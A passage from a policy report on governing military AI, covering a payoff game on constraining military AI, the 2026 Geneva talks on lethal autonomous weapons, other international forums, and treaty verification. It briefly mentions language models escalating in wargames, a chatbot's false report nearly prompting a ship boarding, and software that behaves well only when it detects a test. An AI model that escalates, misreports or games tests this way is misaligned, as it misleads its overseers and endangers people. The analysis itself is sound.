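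An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes the same problem from the commander's point of view. A partner's software recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94, and the commander has 90 seconds to decide, 30 of them for the legal officer's advice. The commander spends some of that time asking, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" Rules agreed beforehand would save that time, so in this case a constraint would make the force faster. But this argument rests on plausible scenarios. Oktenli says the problem is "not yet a live crisis", and neither article measures the effects of the disagreement.

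The evidence on accidental escalation is even weaker. Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, which draws on interviews, a workshop and scenario exercises, concludes that AI can worsen existing risks of accidents and inadvertent escalation but does not by itself make nuclear use more likely. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) also warns that autonomous weapons can lead to unintended escalation, but does not measure the risk. Wargames show that language models can escalate, but not how often armies would follow them. The closest real case is the near-boarding of a Chinese ship, which began with a chatbot's false report and involved no autonomous weapon.

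### A two-player example

A simple game shows what the two sides of the debate disagree about. Two rival countries, A and B, each decide whether to constrain their military AI. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better. If both constrain their AI, each gets 3. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, each gets 2. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the mirror image.

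| A's choice | If B constrains | If B drops constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Constrain | 3 | 1 |
| Drop constraints, ignoring accidents | 4 | 2 |
| Drop constraints, with accidents costing 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

If accidents are left out, A does better by dropping its constraints whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps its constraints, and 2 instead of 1 if B drops them. The same is true for B, so both drop their constraints and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Carns describes this situation when he says that adversaries won't care.

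Now suppose that accidents, such as shooting down friendly aircraft, lower a side's payoff by 1.5 if it drops its constraints. If B keeps its constraints, A gets 3 for keeping its own and 2.5 for dropping them. If B drops its constraints, A gets 1 for keeping its own and 0.5 for dropping them. A should then keep its constraints even if it is certain that B will not.

In this game, a country always gains 1 by dropping its constraints, before subtracting losses from accidents, so its choice depends on whether those losses are above or below 1. If they are 0.5, both countries will drop their constraints and get 1.5 each, half of what they would get if both kept them. Both would benefit from an agreement, but each would gain by cheating, so they would need a way to check on each other. If the losses are above 1, both will keep their constraints without an agreement.

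The most harmful mistake is to underestimate the loss from dropping constraints. If that loss is really 1.5 but both governments believe it is 0.5, both will drop their constraints and get a payoff of 0.5 each instead of 3.

Real armies can also choose differently for each weapon. A ship under missile attack may be lost if it waits for approval to fire, so the gain from automatic fire is far larger than 1 and probably outweighs the accidents. The gain from skipping a check may be close to zero for a drone attacking a warehouse, because the warehouse will still be there tomorrow.

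### What is known about the accident cost

The Patriot figures are the best public measurement, but they are not very precise. With only 11 engagements, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share that hit friendly aircraft runs from about 2% to 52%. The figures also come from one system in one war more than 20 years ago. No army fighting in Gaza, Iran, Ukraine, Russia or Sudan is known to have published how often its AI-guided weapons hit its own side.

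A friendly-fire rate also has to be weighed against the lives the system saved. The Patriots killed three airmen, but nobody has shown publicly how many of the nine Iraqi missiles would have got through if operators had kept tighter control. The automatic system saved lives on balance if tighter control would have let through one missile that killed four people, but the airmen's deaths were needless if a more careful crew would have stopped all nine. The Defense Science Board evidently thought that operators could take more control without giving up the defence, but its public summary contains no such comparison.

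Armies could use exercises to measure both how many accidents a constraint prevents and how many enemy targets it causes drones to miss. They could fly drones with dummy warheads under jamming over a range with enemy, friendly and civilian vehicles, first with the constraint and then without it. They would count the wrong vehicles hit and the enemy vehicles missed, and estimate the losses those missed vehicles would have caused. They would need to repeat the exercise whenever the software changed, because a better model may cause fewer accidents and may also make the constraint less necessary.

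Even a precise figure would leave out many of the people this debate is about. The game measures accidents by the harm a country's own weapons do to that country, so the death of one of its own pilots counts in full, while the death of a civilian on the other side counts only as much as the government chooses. Self-interest therefore gives an army a strong reason to build a check that recognises its own vehicles, but much less reason to build one that recognises an enemy's schools.

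## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

An army has little self-interested reason to protect an enemy's civilians, so many governments want a treaty that would require it to do so. They have pursued one mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties meet in Geneva. The CCW's expert group failed for years to agree on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. In September 2026 it agreed on one, and on a set of "elements" for a future agreement. In November the parties gave the group two more years to write the agreement, but did not decide whether it would be binding.

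### How the convention works

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and covers weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. It has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The parties could add a protocol on autonomous weapons.

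The 128 parties to the CCW decide by consensus. A proposal passes if no state openly objects, so a government that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent, according to a participant's account of the September talks published by the South Korean news site OhmyNews (2026). Human Rights Watch reports that 76 states had called for negotiations by September, and 70 of them were parties. Those 70 make up 55% of the parties, enough to win a majority vote, but under the consensus rule any of the other 58 could block negotiations.

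The talks have moved slowly. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up the expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the United States, France, Russia and Britain objected to any mention of human control in the group's report, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament meetings. In 2021 the Review Conference, where the parties review the whole treaty, sent the subject back to the experts after opposition from Russia, the United States and others (Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*). In 2023 the parties asked the group for a set of elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a political declaration, so states that disagreed about its form could still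 work on the same text.

The rule does keep the main military powers in the talks. Singapore's delegate said a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. The remark is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the experts finished.

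### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, worked from a draft that he revised after each round of talks. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. It adopted its report in the early hours of Saturday 5 September, but the official date is Friday 4 September because the chair had proposed stopping the clock. The UN's disarmament office lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

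The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defined a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator intervening during the process. The adopted definition also depends on what a system can do. The chair explained, in a statement transcribed by the United Nations, that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. A Patriot battery therefore seems to count even while its crew approves each shot, because it also has a mode in which it fires by itself.

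The text does not cover decision-support systems. Lavender, the Gospel and Maven only propose targets, so they fall outside the definition even if an officer approves each target in 20 seconds. The December draft asked states to take measures against automation bias only for autonomous weapons, and it would not have required anyone to recheck the school in Minab.

The definition also excludes weapons whose target has already been chosen by people, such as a drone that steers itself to the lorry its pilot has marked. Delegates disagreed about how this exemption should apply to groups of targets. The ICRC, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh wanted to exempt only attacks on a "group of specific targets", but the adopted text exempts attacks on a "specific group of targets". Pakistan worried that an army could define a "specific group" by its appearance and leave the machine to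 find people who match. OhmyNews gives the example of a group of people in khaki shirts with rucksacks and long objects, who could be soldiers or farmers carrying tools.

The chair tried to close this gap by stating on record that the phrase means a group that the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system picks from it, the system is still an autonomous weapon. Exempted weapons must still be used in accordance with the law of war, and if governments also follow the chair's reading, OhmyNews is too pessimistic in concluding that the wording leaves room for indiscriminate killing on a wide scale. But the chair's explanation is separate from the text, and a government that prefers a looser reading could say that it agreed only to the text.

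### From the December draft to the adopted text

The December draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or for any other reason cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). It also prohibited using any autonomous weapon against civilians, or using one whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. These rules mostly repeat existing law, but a government lawyer could have used the rule on effects to make a manufacturer show how a drone behaves in snow or under jamming.

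France called the adopted prohibitions clear, but Brazil said that they were weaker than in earlier drafts and that the rule on effects had been removed. The ICRC also said that the text no longer prohibited unpredictable weapons. Neither the December draft nor the adopted text bans autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC had asked for such a ban in its August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), because it found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which these weapons would not endanger civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering.

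The December draft also contained several of the limits that engineers can build into a weapon. The table compares its main provisions with the adopted text, as delegates and observers described it.

| December 2025 draft | Adopted text, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Removed |
| No manufacture, acquisition, stockpiling or transfer of weapons that cannot comply with IHL | Removed |
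| Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | Only some control measures kept |
| Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both | Only some control measures kept |
| Use only against military objects and within a defined perimeter | Military-objects rule removed by July |
| No significant change of mission parameters without a human | Removed |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |
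| Rules to apply in design and development as well as use | References to design and development removed |
| Legal review after major modifications | Removed |
| Responsibility stays with people | Kept |

It is unclear from delegates' later statements exactly which limits remained in the text. Norway said the text lists only some of the measures relevant to human control. The ICRC complained that the text restates general principles of international humanitarian law and does not give developers and users the specific guidance they need.

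The cap on the number of attacks was at risk before the last night. The chair left it out of the wording he proposed that week, and Denmark welcomed this, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one afternoon's debate. Nigeria, the ICRC and Norway wanted the cap back. Norway said that requiring a new authorisation after a certain number of attacks was a very practical way to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intent. China wanted to drop the limits on duration and area as well, and keep only the one on types of target. It argued that the lawfulness of an attack depends on principles such as distinction, which armies can meet in different ways on different battlefields.

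China is right that no single time limit suits every weapon, but the draft did not set one. It only required somebody to choose a limit and, as the ICRC pointed out, gave no maximum area or duration. A navy could therefore have allowed a missile-defence gun to run for a week and a drone to search for five minutes.

The rule on mission parameters would have covered a drone that goes out to attack radars, finds none and starts attacking lorries. By September it allowed such a change only if a human carried it out or authorised it. Belgium wanted that human to be someone operating the system, because otherwise an employee of the manufacturer could approve the change. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL, because software may lawfully adjust itself within limits that people set beforehand. Under Israel's version, the software could switch from radars to lorries on its own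 as long as attacking the lorries was lawful. Critics doubt that a machine can make this kind of legal judgement.

Delegates dropped the rule requiring human authorisation of changes to mission parameters, probably in the final hours. On the last evening Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a paragraph on mission parameters, and a week later Norway listed the rule among the measures left out. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

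### Four words and a missing paragraph

The adopted text also omits four words that campaigners considered essential: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. A weapon is predictable if people can know in advance how it will behave, and reliable if it behaves the same way each time. Traceability lets investigators reconstruct what happened, and explainability lets them find out why the weapon chose a particular target. Brazil said that the first three had been in every earlier version, but the December draft contains none of the four. All four were in the July 2026 draft, which the ICRC's August paper describes, and delegates removed them in September.

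The objection to these terms was partly technical. In a debate transcribed by the United Nations, one delegation said that the terms have separate technical meanings, and that a weapon needs to be only predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. The chair acknowledged that some states did not see them as agreed terms of IHL. Defining them could have solved this problem. Without them, the text requires only that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect, so a good manual might be enough even if nobody reads it. The December draft was stronger because it required that people *do* understand a weapon's capabilities and limits. The chair said that he had made the change because actual understanding is difficult to ensure.

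The paragraph on manufacture and transfer would have told states not to make, acquire, stockpile or pass on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that some of them rejected the word "shall" because it sounds like a treaty. Replacing it with "should" would have weakened obligations that states already have, so he cut the whole paragraph on 3 September and suggested that it might return in later negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the cut, and OhmyNews names five more states that did.

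This deletion matters most in wars fought with imported weapons. In Sudan, for example, foreign suppliers could enforce a limit that the warring sides would rather remove. Armenia had also wanted the text to address the risk of buyers diverting such weapons to others.

Human Rights Watch seems to overstate slightly when it says that states also narrowed the text from all international law to international humanitarian law (IHL) alone. The chair described the requirement for human judgement as ensuring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase the United States had proposed. Norway understood this phrase to include human rights law wherever that applies in war. The phrase does leave out police use of autonomous weapons in peacetime, which the ICRC fears will follow once armies have weapons that target people.

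The text keeps some measures for the rest of a weapon's life. On the last evening it still had a paragraph on legal reviews of weapons, and Norway said the final version includes a call for states to reduce bias. But the text no longer requires states to review a weapon again after a major change. The United States said the group had run out of time to agree on when and how to conduct these repeat reviews. The omission is a serious gap for weapons that run on software, because an update can change what a drone recognises as a target without changing its hardware.

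The group agreed that people cannot transfer responsibility for their decisions to a machine. France noted that states still have to work out how to apply this. Without traceability, an investigator may know that some person is responsible but be unable to find out who changed the settings.

### "Control and human judgement"

The longest argument of the final week was about word order. The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September the chair changed this to "control and human judgement", so that "human" described only the judgement. The United States led the states that wanted the change, which included Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China preferred the original, as did Human Rights Watch (2026), which asked for "human" to apply to both.

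Egypt's delegate gave the clearest reason for concern, according to OhmyNews, arguing that control is meaningful only if someone has exercised judgement first. If control comes first, an army might claim to comply just by fitting a safety device to the machine. For example, a timer that ends a drone's search after 20 minutes is a form of control, but it cannot determine whether a market will be open during that time. Pakistan similarly warned that putting control first could suggest that "a machine could control itself".

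Israel supported the new word order because it thought readers could take "human judgement and control" to mean continuous human control over a weapon in operation. People can also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its settings and the decision to launch it. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one of several kinds of control an army needs, and that the essential requirement is for people to make the legal judgements. This is a reasonable description of how such weapons work, since a timer can restrain a drone without a person intervening, but it doesn't explain why "human" could not appear before both nouns.

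The two sides largely agreed that a person need not control a weapon directly at every moment, and Pakistan said they might be closer than they seemed. They disagreed about what people must still be able to do after launch. Ireland proposed that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that nobody can intervene meaningfully when air defences have only seconds to respond, and Finland noted that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway answered that the proposal did not demand constant control, but that if the law requires a fresh judgement at some point, people must be able to apply it to the weapon then.

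The new order stayed, but after days of pressure Ireland and Norway secured an extra sentence. It says that, however control is exercised, human beings need to use their judgement to determine which measures are required to comply with IHL, and "to implement such measures in practice".

This largely answers Egypt's objection, because a timer is no longer enough unless a person has considered whether it is the right measure for the attack. It does not give Ireland and Norway everything they wanted. A commander could decide before launch that a timer and a map boundary are sufficient, set both and send off a drone with no radio link. If a school bus then drives into the area, nobody can call the drone back, yet the commander has arguably complied with the sentence. Pakistan had distinguished during the debate between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to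 act, and the adopted sentence mainly secures care.

### The positions of the main states

Russia told the preparatory meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". It expects autonomous weapons to have advantages that could reduce harm in war. Russia also says that human control is important, but that each state should decide what form it takes.

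The United States has likewise argued that existing law is sufficient, Reuters reported in March in a story carried by ThePrint. Its delegates still took a detailed part in the drafting. They regard a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm as always necessary. They think other measures, such as calling off an attack or deactivating a weapon, should apply only where feasible. They wanted one passage of the draft to be stronger, because the chair had written that those responsible "can" limit a weapon's effects, whereas the Americans said the law requires them to do so. They asked for the next stage to last several years and to include expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law.

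China said that human control should be a core element and that it supports the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW, but it resisted many of the details. Besides the limits on time and area, it questioned the phrase "responsible chain of command" because it considers "responsible" a subjective judgement, though it was willing to be flexible.

Türkiye joined the consensus with a long list of conditions. It does not accept that the text creates any new obligation or requires constant direct human control. It reads "must" throughout the text as referring only to each state's existing obligations, and Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It also said that the group's work should "neither serve as a step towards nor constitute the basis for" a binding instrument, which most of the parties want. Both sides could join the consensus because the text has no stated purpose.

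Austria called the result "quite below our expectations" but good enough as a basis for negotiations. It said humans must always remain in control of these weapons, and it wants a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". It warned that without a protocol, each country will interpret the law for itself.

In the ICRC's view, the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the particular attack, though not necessarily to control the weapon directly. The ICRC wants a binding protocol that would include bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that the group's mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done", and that the only sensible next step was to create the instrument.

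Governments disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons, which weakens the case for relying on that law alone. In September they disagreed about whether a commander has to set a time limit and whether a machine may change its own mission. Detailed guidance could settle some of these disagreements, so a binding treaty may not be the only remedy. But the United States, which prefers to clarify existing law, was among the states that objected to some of the most specific guidance in the draft.

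### The Review Conference of November 2026

The five-day Seventh Review Conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The conference did not launch them, according to an Associated Press story on WFTV (2026). Campaigners mainly blamed Russia, and said the United States also wanted more freedom to develop such weapons.

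The conference's Swiss president told reporters that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on "develop", while the Associated Press reports "elaborate". The practical difference may be small, because governments that try to agree on the wording of an instrument are in effect negotiating it. But a state that opposes a treaty can later say that it never agreed to negotiate one.

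Under the new mandate, the expert group has two years, until 2028, to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. It may also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, under which the group was to develop only elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted such an instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

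The mandate does not settle which autonomous weapons the instrument will prohibit and which it will only regulate. The conference's president expects this to become clear over the next two years. The mandate also leaves open whether the rules removed in September will return. Switzerland wants the group to keep considering them, and the ICRC wants to resolve the outstanding questions during the negotiations. However, restoring deleted text requires consensus, just as adding new text does, and the states that objected to these rules will still be taking part.

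If the group agrees on a binding protocol, the CCW's parties will still have to adopt it, again by consensus, and it will bind only the governments that choose to join.

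## Other international options

Governments that want rules on military AI can also pursue them outside the CCW, in forums where a single objection can't block a text. Some of these efforts cover decision-support systems, which the CCW text leaves out. None has produced a binding rule so far.

### Resolutions on autonomous weapons

The UN General Assembly decides by vote. Its disarmament resolutions are not legally binding, but the votes on them show how many governments support an idea, and the Assembly can use a resolution to start a negotiation. Its First Committee, which includes every member state, votes on each draft resolution in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes in December.

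In November 2025 the committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it in December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records that Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and that China and Türkiye abstained. On 29 October 2026 the committee approved a new resolution by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that the same states except Burundi opposed it and that China abstained again. Support in the committee grew by seven votes in a year, but eight more states took part, so the share in favour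 stayed at about 92%.

The wording also became stronger. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW's parties to complete their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations", while the 2026 resolution called for negotiations on an instrument. Three weeks later, the CCW's parties gave their experts until 2028 and avoided the word "negotiate".

Some states that voted yes do not want a treaty. In August the campaign counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, and more than 95 spoke in favour of a treaty at the November conference, according to Anews. In early October the United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, as Excélsior reports, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted a treaty within one year.

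### The Assembly's talks on military AI

The resolutions on autonomous weapons do not cover software like Lavender or Maven, but a separate series, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, deals with AI in the military domain as a whole. The Assembly adopted the latest in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one, objecting that it risked "creating a global governance regime", according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The objection seems exaggerated, since the resolution's main practical result was a three-day meeting, although its sponsors hope that meetings will lead to something more.

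The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants discussed decision-support systems, including Maven's role in Iran. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information sharing and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia opposed any binding measure. Most participants thought more talks would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador asked states to prepare follow-up steps for the Assembly's autumn session. It is unclear what the Assembly will do next.

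Human Rights Watch asked the meeting for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions", to last until states have agreed on safeguards. This would cover decision-support systems more directly than any other proposal. But the word "basis" leaves a loophole, because any army could argue that the officer's judgement is the basis of an attack and the software is only an input. The Israeli military already describes Lavender as a database. A moratorium would be harder to evade if it named specific functions, such as scoring people as likely fighters or proposing buildings to bomb.

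Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on weapons and the conduct of hostilities, wants specific limits on support systems that remove people from the targeting process, according to *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026).

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea also started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring officials together with companies and academics. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the hosts put forward *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026). It calls for decision-support systems to "support, not replace" human judgement, and for armies to take training and fatigue into account when deciding how much a person has to do. It also invites states to keep audit trails, report incidents and consider digital forensics for investigations. The document includes traceability and explainability,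 which negotiators cut from the Geneva text.

An army that followed this advice could probably have answered the question about AI in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq. But the document only invites states to act, and it lets them withhold information for national security reasons.

Even so, only 35 of the 85 states that attended endorsed the document on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 states, including Britain, France, Pakistan, Türkiye and Ukraine, but not Russia, Israel, Iran or Sudan. More than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's text in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the second's in 2024. The United States had endorsed both and China the first, so this was the first REAIM document that neither country endorsed, as RSIS's *The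 Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes.

The document's demands are so modest that they can hardly explain the drop. RSIS mentions worsening US relations with China and with Europe, which was then arguing with the United States over Greenland. One analyst, quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, thinks China distrusts vague terms such as "responsible use" and fears rules that would entrench a Western lead. The summit ended with no announcement of a fourth.

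### The US-led declaration

The United States launched its own *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023, and 47 states had endorsed it by that November, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, not including China or Russia.

The declaration asks armed forces to conduct legal reviews of weapons, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, train users against automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It counts decision-support systems as military AI, as Defense and Munitions notes. On paper, the United States promised more for software like Maven than Directive 3000.09 requires, because the directive covers only weapons. An early version of the declaration asked states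 to keep human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version left this out.

The declaration is not binding, and its current status is unclear. The Trump administration is not known to have withdrawn from it, but has cut most of the Pentagon's staff working on civilian harm and told officials that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Other endorsers can still follow the text without the United States, but the US government no longer recruits new members as it used to.

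### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China could reach an agreement without other states. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not cover the warning software that would inform that decision. A year later the UN General Assembly called for human control over nuclear command and communications systems in general, in a resolution adopted by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and every other nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained.

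In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Such a channel might have helped that spring if US forces had gone ahead with boarding a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. Washington could have explained the error quickly, whether or not Beijing believed it.

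The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their agreement on military AI in an interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first rule would require a person to be involved in every strike on a list that Maven compiles, while under the second, one presidential order to start the war in Iran could cover all 13,000 targets of the first month.

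VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, so the statements can't settle which version is right. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Because neither government has written the agreement down, it would be hard for either to accuse the other of breaking it.

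The understanding may still be a start, and the leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### A treaty without the main powers

Article 8 of the CCW allows negotiations to start without consensus. Any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of at least 65 parties agrees, the UN secretary-general convenes a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommends this route and counts 66 parties that had said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text. That is only one more than the minimum, and some of the 66 may not want to force a conference on the United States and Russia. Article 8 also requires the conference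 to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so a majority could convene the conference and still be unable to adopt a protocol.

The General Assembly could instead convene a negotiation that decides by vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. When that treaty's members met to review it in late 2026, 75 states called for human control of nuclear weapons, and all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to ETV Bharat.

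Willing states can also negotiate entirely on their own, as they did over cluster munitions. These are bombs and shells that scatter many bomblets, some of which fail to explode on landing and later kill civilians. In November 2006 the CCW's review conference failed to agree to negotiate a ban. Norway invited interested governments to Oslo three months later, and in May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin. It prohibits using, making, stockpiling and transferring cluster munitions. The treaty has more than 100 members, which by the end of 2023 had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions.

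The United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine never joined the treaty banning cluster munitions. Russia and Ukraine have both used them in their war, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in 2025 because of the threat from Russia. The ban still had some influence in countries that did not join. Textron, then the last American manufacturer, stopped production in 2016, partly because the political climate had made foreign sales difficult.

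A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could restore the rules that negotiators deleted in September, ban weapons that target people, and cover decision support. It would not bind Russia, whose drones were probably choosing their own targets in Zaporizhzhia. It would probably not bind Türkiye, which makes some of the Sudanese army's drones and rejects any step towards a binding instrument. Negotiators would also lose much of the technical knowledge that the main producers bring to Geneva.

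Public shame would probably work less well against autonomous weapons than it did against cluster munitions, because their use may be harder to prove. Anyone can photograph an unexploded bomblet in a field, but a drone that chose its own target may leave the same crater as one with a pilot.

### The options compared

| Option | Who is in it | What it asks | Binding? | Covers decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
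| Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | 163 states in favour in October 2026; the United States and Russia against | Negotiations on an instrument | No | No |
| Assembly process on military AI | 167 states in favour in December 2025; the United States and Russia against | Talks on risks and possible rules | No | Yes |
| REAIM's *Pathways to Action* | 45 states, without the United States, China or Russia | Testing, legal reviews, audit trails | No | Yes |
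| Political Declaration | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States | Senior oversight, training, a way to switch systems off | No | Yes |
| US-China understanding of November 2026 | Two states | A person involved in at least major military operations | No, and unwritten | Unclear |
| Treaty outside the CCW | States that choose to join | Whatever they negotiate | Yes, for members | Only if they include it |

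### What an inspector could check

Even a binding treaty would be hard to enforce, because software is much easier to hide than missiles. New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, let each side inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year and count warheads and launchers. Counting works when a country that cheats needs months to build another missile, but an army could load forbidden software onto a thousand drones in an afternoon and delete it before the inspectors' next visit.

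Suppose a treaty bans software that attacks people, and 5% of a large drone fleet runs it. An inspector who examines 59 drones chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that runs the banned software. But the inspection shows only what the drones were running at that moment. Inspectors could detect later changes by recording a cryptographic hash of an approved version and checking drones against it. They would need access to the drones at short notice, even in wartime, and the hash would not show what the approved version does.

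Testing can't fully resolve that either. Human Rights Watch notes that mathematical proofs of reliability are hard to apply to AI, and that simulations and trials provide only partial evidence. A dishonest state could also write software that behaves well only when it detects a test, as Volkswagen did with the emissions controls in its diesel cars.

Inspections work better on hardware than on software. An inspector can see whether a drone has an antenna, whether its warhead needs a signal from an operator before it will arm, and whether a separate chip runs the timer. An army can alter these too, but it has to open up every drone, which takes longer and is harder to hide than changing software. States that want verifiable limits should build as many of them as possible into the hardware.

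Foreign inspectors might have more success counting the people who review targets than examining targeting software, which runs on classified networks that no army is likely to let them query. If a treaty required a 20-minute review of every target, an army striking 400 targets a day would need about six reviewers on duty at all hours. Inspectors could compare staff rosters with the number of strikes, some of which outsiders can count from satellite pictures. An army with only two reviewers on duty could not be complying at that rate, though a full roster wouldn't prove that anyone had checked carefully.

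None of the existing options provides for inspections like these. The closest is REAIM's suggestion of voluntary visits to facilities, "where feasible and consistent with national security". Investigators of an individual attack would get better evidence from sealed records and wreckage than from a visit to a base.

Some weapons bans have held without inspectors. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no verification system, and no army is known to have used such lasers on a large scale since. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, and they have shown much more interest in autonomous weapons. The Pentagon alone is seeking $55 billion for autonomous warfare in a single year.
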